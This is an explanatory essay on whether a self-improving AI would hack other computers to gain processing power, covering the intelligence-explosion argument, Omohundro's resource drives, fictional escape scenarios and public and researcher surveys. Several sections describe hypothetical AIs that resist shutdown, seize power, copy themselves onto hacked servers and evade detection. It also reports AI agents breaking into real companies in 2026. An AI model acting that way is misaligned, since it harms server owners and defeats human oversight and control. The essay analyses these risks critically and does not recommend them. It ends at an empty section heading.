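# Would a self-improving AI hack its way to more computing power? The belief, the argument and the evidence

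## The scenario, its origins and the claims it combines

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If this process kept AI progress accelerating, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about this possibility since around 1960. Popular versions often add the claim that an advanced AI would break into other people's computers and take their processing power.

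In the usual version of the combined story, a company builds an AI that is good at AI research. The AI finds ways to make itself more capable, including at hacking. It breaks into servers on the internet and installs copies of itself there, which gives it more processing power than its developer provided. It uses that power to improve itself again, becomes a better hacker and breaks into more servers. Each round takes less time than the last, and by the time anyone understands what is happening, the AI is far beyond human control.

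People who argue about this scenario are often arguing about different parts of it. Some parts require little more than a clever computer worm, while others depend on machines that outperform every human scientist. Telling these parts apart requires a few technical terms.

### What an AI copies, and what it runs on

A modern AI model is a large artificial neural network, a program that turns an input such as a question into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They are set during training, when the developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, some fairly ordinary software and suitable chips can run the model. AI 2027 (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel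 Kokotajlo and four co-authors, puts the weights of one imagined future model at about 3 terabytes, which would fit on a single external hard drive. To install a working copy of itself on another machine (self-replication), an AI has to copy this file there.

Running a finished model, for example to produce a chatbot's answer, is called inference. A stolen copy on a hacked server needs only enough hardware for inference, but producing a better model ordinarily also takes experiments and training runs, which use far more hardware.

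Compute is the processing power that either activity uses. Engineers count it in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the training of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, so one chip would need more than 600 years to do that training. Developers finish in months by running thousands of chips at the same time. Since data centres hold many kinds of chip, researchers often convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

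An AI can be improved with more compute or with better algorithms, which get the same ability from less compute or more ability from the same amount. AI 2027 attributes about half of recent AI progress to algorithms. An AI that discovered better algorithms could therefore improve without more chips.

### Five claims and two loops

The popular story combines five claims, any of which could be true while others are false:

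1. AI can do AI research, including the parts that call for judgement about what to try next.
2. The gains compound. Each improvement speeds up the search for the next by more than enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.
3. An AI can copy itself to machines it does not own, and keep running there.
4. Those machines add up to useful compute, enough of it and well enough connected to run or improve a large model.
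5. All this happens faster than people can respond.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. An AI might be an excellent researcher in a field where each discovery takes more effort than the last, so that progress stays fast but never explodes. It might copy itself onto ten thousand office computers that are too small and too slowly connected to run it at a useful speed. Or it might spread for a month while security teams delete it faster than it can improve.

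The claims about AI research and compounding gains together describe the software loop, in which an AI improves itself through better algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. The claims about copying and useful compute describe the seizure loop, in which an AI takes computing power without the owner's permission (seized compute), uses it to become more capable, and can then take more. The seizure loop also needs its own compounding claim, that each group of seized machines helps the AI seize the next. Speed matters to both loops. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days to months; in a slow takeoff, this takes years or decades.

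Either loop could run without the other. A company could use its AI for AI research inside its own secure data centres, on chips it had paid for. If the first two claims held, the software loop would run there even if every other network were perfectly secure. A worm carrying a language model could spread across the internet for years, using stolen machines to find more machines to steal, without ever designing a better model. It could do this even if AI research had steeply diminishing returns.

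### The machine that designs machines

Worry about machines that outthink people is about as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, who asked where people would stand if machines became more intelligent than them. Turing acknowledged that people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", a remedy that suits a machine in one place.

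The idea of self-improvement in the scenario came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He had used the word "explosion" for the same idea in a lecture at IBM in 1959.

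Good's passage contains only the first two of the five claims. The machine improves through design work. It doesn't break into anything, and in 1965 there was hardly anything to break into, since the first link of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, dates from 1969. The passage also gives little support for the compounding claim. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better one, but this assumes that the better machine can make the next improvement, which may be harder, at least as quickly. If it can't, progress from one machine to the next levels off.

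Good's paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it was not mainly a warning. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in his essay *Technological Singularity*. The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it.

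Later writers said more about speed. In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program might advance rapidly within a single project while the rest of the world made little progress. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and to spread between them. The institute later published their exchange as a book. The disagreement over the software loop continues.

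The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known academic treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and he thought one of the two highly likely. Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the hypothesis, points out that its defenders have very large growth in mind. David Chalmers, for instance, considered a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. An AI that only matched a good research team, or modestly outperformed it, would therefore fall short of what these arguments describe.

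### Why more computing power helps with almost any goal

Good gave no reason for an AI to steal. That reason comes from a separate argument, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in the paper Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games, and the reasoning goes step by step:

- The robot picks whichever actions it predicts will lead to the most wins.
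- More processing power would let it look further ahead in each game, and so win more.
- Actions that bring in processing power therefore score well.
- Nothing in the goal counts against theft, so breaking into other people's computers scores well too, whenever it looks likely to work.

The argument works in much the same way with a goal other than chess. Extra resources rarely hurt, since a system can leave idle whatever it cannot use. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

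The same reasoning covers other parts of the popular story. Two copies of the robot can play more games than one, and if they are in different places, losing one does less damage. A better chess algorithm has to be developed only once and then helps in every later game, so the robot also has reason to improve itself. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off and would "try to break into other machines and copy itself". He thought that barriers against self-modification would mostly fail, since a capable system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on Omohundro's site, states each drive in a single if-then sentence.

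Bostrom similarly argued that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found these arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and tried to express them mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

Taken at face value, the argument supports only part of the popular story. It gives a system a reason to get more compute but leaves open how the system would get it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists trade first and theft third among the ways of taking resources from others. Whether theft beats renting depends on prices, the odds of getting caught, and what happens to an AI that gets caught. The argument also has no bearing on whether extra compute would set off runaway improvement. A chess robot that steals servers just to search more moves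 does harm, but it may never become more intelligent.

A blunter objection is that AI systems have no goals at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a reply to Omohundro from a research project at Utrecht University, argues this using a real chess program. People define the game as the space the program searches and write the rules for searching it, so the goal of winning belongs to them. The objection seems right for that kind of program, which can only make legal chess moves and so cannot break into a server. It is much weaker for an AI agent that can type commands into a computer with an internet connection. Breaking into a server is one of that agent's possible actions, and it would harm the server's owner whether the goal belonged to the agent or to a person.

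It is harder to determine whether training produces anything like Omohundro's chess robot, which weighs every action against one simple goal. Developers train current models on vast amounts of human text and then on instructions, including instructions to stay within the law. Knowing how reliably that training holds requires empirical evidence, which the chess robot example doesn't provide.

### Hacked servers in recent scenarios

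In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a vignette that applies the resource argument to a language model. He imagined a successor to GPT-4 in about 2030, with superhuman programming and hacking skills, that has been trained to look up information that helps with its tasks. A curious user tells it to collect every fact it can find in physics and leaves it running in a loop for several weeks. The long record of its past searches is fed back into the model, which strengthens its habit of acquiring information until the habit overrides its safety training. The model could gather information faster with more computing power, so it hacks into machines with GPUs, the graphics chips that AI runs on, and starts more copies of itself.

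In this story, the biggest data centres are too well guarded, so the model uses smaller ones or botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and ends up with thousands of copies. Steinhardt calculates that 2,600 copies working for one week do 2,600 weeks of thinking, or 50 years' worth. The copies spend part of that time finding security holes that nobody else knows about, which gives them access to more machines. This is a seizure loop with almost no software loop, because the copies never design a better model.

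One reader of the vignette questioned why a model that is only continuing a pattern of looking things up would jump to hacking, which is a quite different way of getting information. A second vignette by Steinhardt avoids this problem because people train the model to seek compute. A government prepares it for a cyberattack by deliberately teaching it to run copies on hacked computers and to make smaller versions of itself to fit each one. The shrinking damages the restrictions on its targets, and some copies begin to spread to everything they can reach. Steinhardt found this version more plausible than the physics one. For each of his scenarios, he gave a 3% to 20% chance that "something like it" would be possible once an AI that capable existed, which is different from the chance that it will happen. He added that hacking had turned out harder than he expected when he looked into the details,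 which had moderately lowered his estimates.

AI 2027, probably the most widely discussed of the recent scenarios, keeps the two loops separate. In January 2027 of its fictional timeline, a safety team finds that a model named Agent-2 could, if it escaped, hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The scenario presents this as a test of ability and leaves open whether the model would try. The self-improvement takes place on the company's own hardware. Three of its data centres run copies of Agent-2 that generate training data, and two more update the weights. By March the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Chinese spies, rather than the model itself, copy Agent-2's weights onto machines outside the company.

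Ånestrand (2025) takes rogue AI seriously but treats wide spread as compatible with very little self-improvement. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a variant of the AI 2027 scenario in which self-replicating AIs get loose in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. Most of them earn money, legally or otherwise, and spend much of it on computing power. They still fall behind the big laboratories' models because they only have enough compute to tune their weights slightly and improve their supporting software. Wide spread and substantial self-improvement combine only in October 2027, when a far more capable model escapes from its developer, spreads across other people's infrastructure and begins to build its own successor.

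Readers who have never read a forecasting scenario may know the story from a bestseller or a film. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a fictional account of an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control. The best-known malign computer on film is still HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Stanley Kubrick consulted Good on the film, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. HAL runs on a single spaceship, and an astronaut defeats it by pulling out its memory modules, much as Turing had suggested. *Terminator 3* (2003) comes closer to the modern story. Its heroes look for the central computer of Skynet, an AI that is about to start a nuclear war, and learn that there isn't one because Skynet is software that has already spread to ordinary computers all over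 the world.

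## What surveys show the public believes

Many people know this story, but pollsters do not seem to have asked how many believe it. A short search, mostly of American polls, found no question about an AI that improves itself and hacks into servers to get more computing power. It covered polls from the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. An academic survey or a poll from another country may have included such a question.

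Pollsters have asked separately about most parts of this scenario: self-improvement, hacking, power-seeking, loss of control and human extinction. The answers show that most Americans worry about AI, but much less about how people think a disaster would happen. Some answers also change a great deal with the wording of the question.

### Self-improvement, hacking and power-seeking

The closest question on self-improvement is in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 US adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would clearly exceed the best people at almost every mental task, including designing better AI. They then rated six risks as good or bad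 reasons not to build it. Of the respondents, 64% called "systems improving beyond human intervention" a good reason and 22% called it a bad one.

That question measures what people count as a reason for caution, not what they expect to happen. Someone can think runaway self-improvement is unlikely and still call it a good reason not to build the systems. The six risks ranged from human extinction to changes in society's values, yet all scored between 61% and 66%, so many respondents were probably expressing a general unease about AI. However, 67% also called solving major scientific problems a good reason to build the same systems.

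The survey also asked how likely it was that expert-level AI, which performs about as well as skilled professionals, would quickly lead to superhuman AI. This is close to asking about a fast takeoff. Respondents had read in the description of superhuman AI that many AI researchers thought this step could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Even so, few expected a quick jump, according to Bryson Gillette. Since the description pushed respondents towards expecting one, their doubt is fairly good evidence that most Americans did not believe in a fast takeoff in the autumn of 2025.

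The closest survey question about hacking comes from an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI "hacking secure computer systems", more than the 65% who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, so at least 40% saw a high risk of hacking but not of extinction. The hacking question covers criminals using AI tools as well as AI acting alone, and neither requires an AI that can improve itself.

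Public First, a British polling firm, asked Americans to suppose that a superintelligent AI arrived within thirty years, and then to rate how likely several consequences were. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47% thought the AI was likely to seek power for itself, and 40% thought it was likely to try to destroy human civilisation. The director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants the US to adopt AI widely and thinks many fears about it are exaggerated, wrote the report's foreword.

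Because of the word "suppose", these figures are not forecasts. People who thought a superintelligence would never exist could still say what it would do if it did. The AI in these answers, which actively tries to destroy civilisation, also sounds more like an enemy than like the machine in Omohundro's resource argument, which has a harmless goal and takes computing power because it is useful. Only about 30% thought a superintelligence was likely to speed up economic growth radically, so some of the people who expected a hostile machine did not expect it to have this effect.

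These answers can't be combined to show how many people believe the popular story, in which hacking feeds self-improvement. Even if the 73% and the 64% came from the same sample, and were the shares who believed in AI hacking and in runaway self-improvement, the share who believed in both could be anywhere from 37% to 64%, depending on how far the two groups overlapped. People who believed in both might still not think that one would feed the other.

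In that story, the AI also acts without instructions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Because respondents had to choose, the results don't show how many had both worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that asked about each worry separately. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing them.

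### Why answers about extinction differ so much

Public First had already run a British survey in March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old. Its age makes it a poor guide to opinion now, but it is useful for another reason. Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023), in *What does the public think about AI?*, put several questions about catastrophe to the same 2,003 adults, so the differences between the answers cannot come from differences between samples:

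- 49% were worried about AI when they considered dangers over the next fifty years. For a major international war the figure was 83%.
- 29% considered an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation an important risk of advanced AI.
- 21% put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years at 10% or more.
- 20% thought there was a real risk that AI would cause a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years, the lowest share for any danger on the list.

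A newspaper could fairly have reported either that half of Britons feared AI or that only a fifth (21%) did. Excluding people who gave no opinion raises the lower figure to 27%.

More recent polls differ even more. The magazine The Argument polled registered American voters and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The table compares its result with others on the same subject.

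| What people were answering | Result | Respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI causes human extinction within 100 years | 21% said at least 10% | 2,003 UK adults, March 2023 | Dupont and colleagues |
| The chance that a superintelligence causes human extinction within 100 years | 22% said more than 10% | US adults, 2024 | Dupont and colleagues |
| Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely | 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | Jain |
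| The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said it was high | US adults, October 2026 | ABC News |
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned | US adults, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Some of this variation may reflect real differences between countries and years. But Quinnipiac and ABC News published their polls only three weeks apart, and their figures differ by 40 points. Quinnipiac's question is much easier to agree with. Its 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival with the 35% who were "somewhat concerned". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, but would be unlikely to call the risk high.

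All five questions mention AI, which reminds people of a danger they may not have been thinking about. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked British adults about likely causes of human extinction without suggesting any, only 9% named AI. An open question probably gives too low a figure, because people tend to write down the first one or two things that come to mind. Even so, the result suggests that most people did not see AI as the obvious cause of extinction.

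Questions that ask for a probability have a different problem because a sizeable group of people gives high numbers for almost any catastrophe, or uses 10% to mean "it could happen". In the 2024 American survey by Dupont and colleagues, 22% of people saw a more than 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within a century. The share was five percentage points lower for an asteroid, at about 17%, although the real chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity this century is a tiny fraction of 1%. Some of the 22% probably answered the AI question in the same way.

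People who dismiss the danger do not necessarily reject the argument for it. In the British survey, around half of those with an opinion put the chance of extinction through AI below 1%. When Dupont and colleagues asked them why, only 12% said that nobody would develop advanced AI within the next hundred years, while 61% said that something else was more likely to destroy civilisation first. Someone who gave the second answer may think that a self-improving AI is possible but worry more about nuclear war.

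People can also call extinction through AI likely in a survey without ranking AI among their main concerns. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who called extinction through AI likely, or 25% of all respondents, left AI out of their top two. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. Alternatively, many who answered "likely" may never have held a firm belief and picked the answer that seemed closest when asked.

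### Agreeing with statements and choosing between options

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, a habit researchers call acquiescence. This makes agree-or-disagree questions risky to rely on.

Several of the highest figures on control of AI come from questions of this kind. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a think tank's report on its own survey of 1,007 likely voters, from 10 and 11 June 2026. It includes three statements about control:

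- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed and 6% disagreed).
- Losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious risk, and Congress should make sure that someone deals with it (84% and 7%).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it (82% and 8%).

The statement about Congress combines two claims, so voters who accept only one cannot say so. People can agree with the off-switch statement without believing AI is dangerous, just as most would want an emergency stop button on an escalator. In the same survey, support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions that did not use the agree/disagree format. Those questions were about different policies, so acquiescence may explain only part of the gap. A cleaner test would give half the sample a statement and the other half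 its opposite, then compare how many people agreed with each.

Answers also depend on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, 38% chose the ban. The difference was larger for a ban on AI more powerful than today's, which 63% chose over no regulation but only 21% chose over mandatory safety standards. Many of the people who chose a ban over no rules were apparently rejecting the lack of rules. Someone who saw only the 63% could wrongly conclude that most voters thought more powerful AI was too dangerous to build.

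Americans also favour human control of AI when they are not asked to agree with a statement. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked them how important various government goals were. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, which is close to the AI Policy Institute's result. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so the concern was not specific to runaway machines.

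The sponsor doesn't seem to explain the general pattern either. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its survey found strong support for them. But a Quinnipiac University poll found similar support, with 86% in favor of independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. A sponsor can still influence the results by choosing which questions to ask and what respondents read beforehand, as the description of a transition within "months or even weeks" shows.

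Polls can differ on which age groups are most worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those aged 65 and over. The autumn polls found the opposite pattern. ABC News reports that 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over, and the Associated Press and NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The questions were different, and a lot happened between June and October. The samples also differed, because the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels, while Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses. A margin of error accounts for chance in who is sampled, but not for the possibility that young people who volunteer for online surveys are unusually keen on technology.

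### Opinion after the hacking incidents of 2026

The available surveys that asked the same question before and after the break-ins by AI agents show little change in the answers. Such comparisons are the best way to check whether the break-ins made the story more believable. In September 2026, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from March, before the incidents became public.

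The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September said AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. The rise since August could be due to chance, which can move a figure by about three points in a poll of that size. The August poll also came after the first reports of the attack in July, so it does not measure opinion before the news.

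Both questions are about AI in general, so opinions on jobs or schools may have hidden any effect from hacking. ABC News's question is much closer to the subject, but it was asked only once, in October, so we can't tell whether fewer than 73% would have seen a high risk of AI hacking in the spring. In September, the news also widely covered AI executives' calls for a slower pace. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed that news, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the break-ins from that of the warnings.

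### What people know and what they picture

Remarks from two respondents suggest that films partly shape how people imagine an AI takeover. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry about AI was losing his job, told the Associated Press about *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. In the 2024 survey by Dupont and colleagues, a woman who wanted the US to develop AI responsibly, even if China took the lead, wrote that anyone who had seen *Terminator* wouldn't be asking such questions. Neither remark mentions self-improvement or stolen computing power. Two remarks are weak evidence, but they show that someone can fear a machine takeover without having those ideas in mind.

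Most people would also have to form a view of that mechanism while answering the survey. In 2024, only 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked, and 44% had not known that leading companies were trying to build a superintelligence. In the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette tested what people knew about AI's current abilities. Just under half correctly judged whether it could deceive people, and fewer correctly judged whether it could act to avoid being shut down.

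People who did well on that test were more worried about self-improvement. Of the high scorers, 75% called systems improving beyond human intervention a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the low scorers. Part of this gap may come from people who know little about AI hesitating to give an opinion either way, rather than from knowledge leading to worry. Low scorers were also less likely to call the benefits a good reason to build AI. For example, 68% of them said this about curing diseases with expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers.

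### A question that would measure the belief

These surveys can show how many people worry about AI, which policies they prefer and roughly how many think a disaster is likely. To measure belief in the mechanism, pollsters would have to ask about each claim and find out what people thought before hearing the story.

A survey could begin by asking people to answer this question in their own words: "Some people think that humans could lose control of advanced AI, and others think this will not happen. If it did happen, how do you think it would come about?" The share who mentioned self-improvement, hacking or a need for computing power would show how many already had this scenario, or part of it, in mind.

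The next part would cover the five claims, with one more about motive, since an AI that could seize computers might never try:

*These questions are about the period up to the end of 2040. For each one, please give the number of chances in 100, or say that you don't know.*

1. *What are the chances that AI systems will be able to do all the research needed to build better AI, without help from people?*
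2. *Suppose they can. What are the chances that each improvement will make the next one come sooner, so that progress keeps speeding up?*
3. *Suppose it does. What are the chances that one of these systems will try to copy itself onto other people's computers without anyone telling it to?*
4. *Suppose one tries. What are the chances that its copies will still be running there a month later?*
5. *Suppose they are. What are the chances that those computers will give it enough processing power to build a more capable version of itself?*
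6. *Suppose they do. What are the chances that it will get beyond human control before people can stop it?*

The survey would also ask, in a single question, how likely the whole story is. A random half of the respondents would answer that question before the six steps and the other half after, which would show whether thinking through the steps changed people's minds.

Each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying a person's six answers gives the chance they imply for the whole story. Answering 60 every time implies about 5 chances in 100, and answering 80 every time implies about 26. If someone who gave either set of answers put the whole story at 50, they would be finding it more convincing than their answers about the steps justify. Psychologists have often found this with detailed stories, because each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less probable.

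Two more questions would help interpret the answers. One would ask for the chances that humans lose control of AI in any way. A person who answers 40 to that and 2 to the whole story is afraid of AI but doesn't believe this account. The other would ask about a danger whose probability is almost certainly tiny, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity, to identify people who give high numbers to everything.

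## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers have answered a more direct question than the public has. In 2016 a project called AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, began asking people who publish at the main AI conferences what they thought of the argument for an intelligence explosion. It repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the wording. Respondents read an argument in two steps and say how likely they find it to be "broadly correct":

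1. If AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI".
2. "Over a short period (less than 5 years)", this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", which means more than ten times as fast.

The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, but 299 answered this question, because most questions went to a random subset of participants to keep the survey short. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full distribution of answers.

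| Answer | Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 9% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 20% |
| About even chance | 41–60% | 24% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 23% |

Between 29% and 53% of the researchers gave the argument at least even odds. Summaries sometimes report the share as 53%, but that figure adds up the top three rows, and the third row starts at 41%, so it may include people who thought the argument more likely wrong than right. Given the sample size, the 53% also has a margin of error of about six points either way.

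In 2016, 12% of respondents chose "quite likely" and 17% chose "likely". The total, 29%, was the same in 2023, although ChatGPT had been released in between. The wording also makes the argument fairly easy to accept, because it begins with an "if" and its conclusion is only that progress "could" become ten times faster. Someone who expects humans to do most research for another century can still call it likely.

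AI Impacts put two related questions to other random groups of about 300 people each. Both told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The median respondent in 2023 then gave these answers:

- The chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty years.
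- The chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

Most respondents therefore expected large effects eventually but thought a sudden jump unlikely. A fast takeoff would take only days to months. A respondent who gave a 10% chance of large effects within two years could not consistently give a fast takeoff more than 10%.

However, the two years begin only when machines can do every task, including physical work such as wiring a house. An AI could take over all of AI research long before then. Much of the acceleration might be over by the time the two years began, so someone who believed in a fast takeoff could still give a low answer.

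AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042. Their median probability of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. The article doesn't cover the intelligence explosion question, but the 2023 answers to it may also be out of date, since these estimates moved towards earlier and more dangerous AI.

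### Hacking and seized compute

The intelligence explosion argument is about how fast technology would advance once AI does the research, and it does not depend on AI seizing computing power. A researcher could therefore answer "quite likely" to the question about it and still think that an AI breaking into servers was nonsense. The answers are evidence about whether AI-driven progress would compound, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI would repeatedly seize computing power to improve itself.

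In a more relevant part of the 2023 survey, respondents read a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. One of its premises is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and "to acquire physical and computational resources", which is Omohundro's resource argument in brief. Of the 1,322 people who answered, 54% called the problem Russell describes very important or among the most important in the field, and 14% called it unimportant or not real.

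But the respondents were rating the whole passage, and its main point is that a machine may deliver what someone asked for instead of what they wanted, as in the story of King Midas. A respondent could take that seriously without believing the premise about resources. Even someone who accepted the premise might expect an AI to rent computers rather than hack into them.

AI Impacts also gave about 650 people a list of eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, "take actions to attain power", which is the motive the popular story depends on.

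Many AI experts may not know the argument for that motive. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for a 2025 paper on why experts disagree about existential risk. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the general form of the resource argument, yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

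### How researchers picture automated AI research

To learn the reasoning behind such views, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at one of the leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people.

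Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path towards it, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project while people choose the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles alone. One professor said that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process. All but two of the participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automated research, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast it would go.

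Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, since they use models and tools before outsiders can. But people who already expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies, and hearing the idea from colleagues every day may make it seem more plausible. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

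*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) links the academics' caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for promising more than it could deliver and academics learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. They remain somewhat more cautious, but according to the paper it has become very hard to find concrete tasks that researchers are confident AI will remain unable to do for long. Some researchers say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

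Of the 20 interview participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use and a fifth expected public release. In ten interviews, participants cited a shortage of compute as one reason to keep them internal, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1,000,000 in salaries. In this account, a company short of compute would take it from its own customers, and an AI with the goal of faster research would not need to steal chips if its developer was already willing to reassign them.

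The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers, because almost everyone in the sample had some connection to the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, including people who had written papers on self-improvement and intelligence explosions. They found ten of their participants through personal contacts and recommendations, though they did ask recommenders to suggest people who would disagree with them.

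### Who takes part in the surveys

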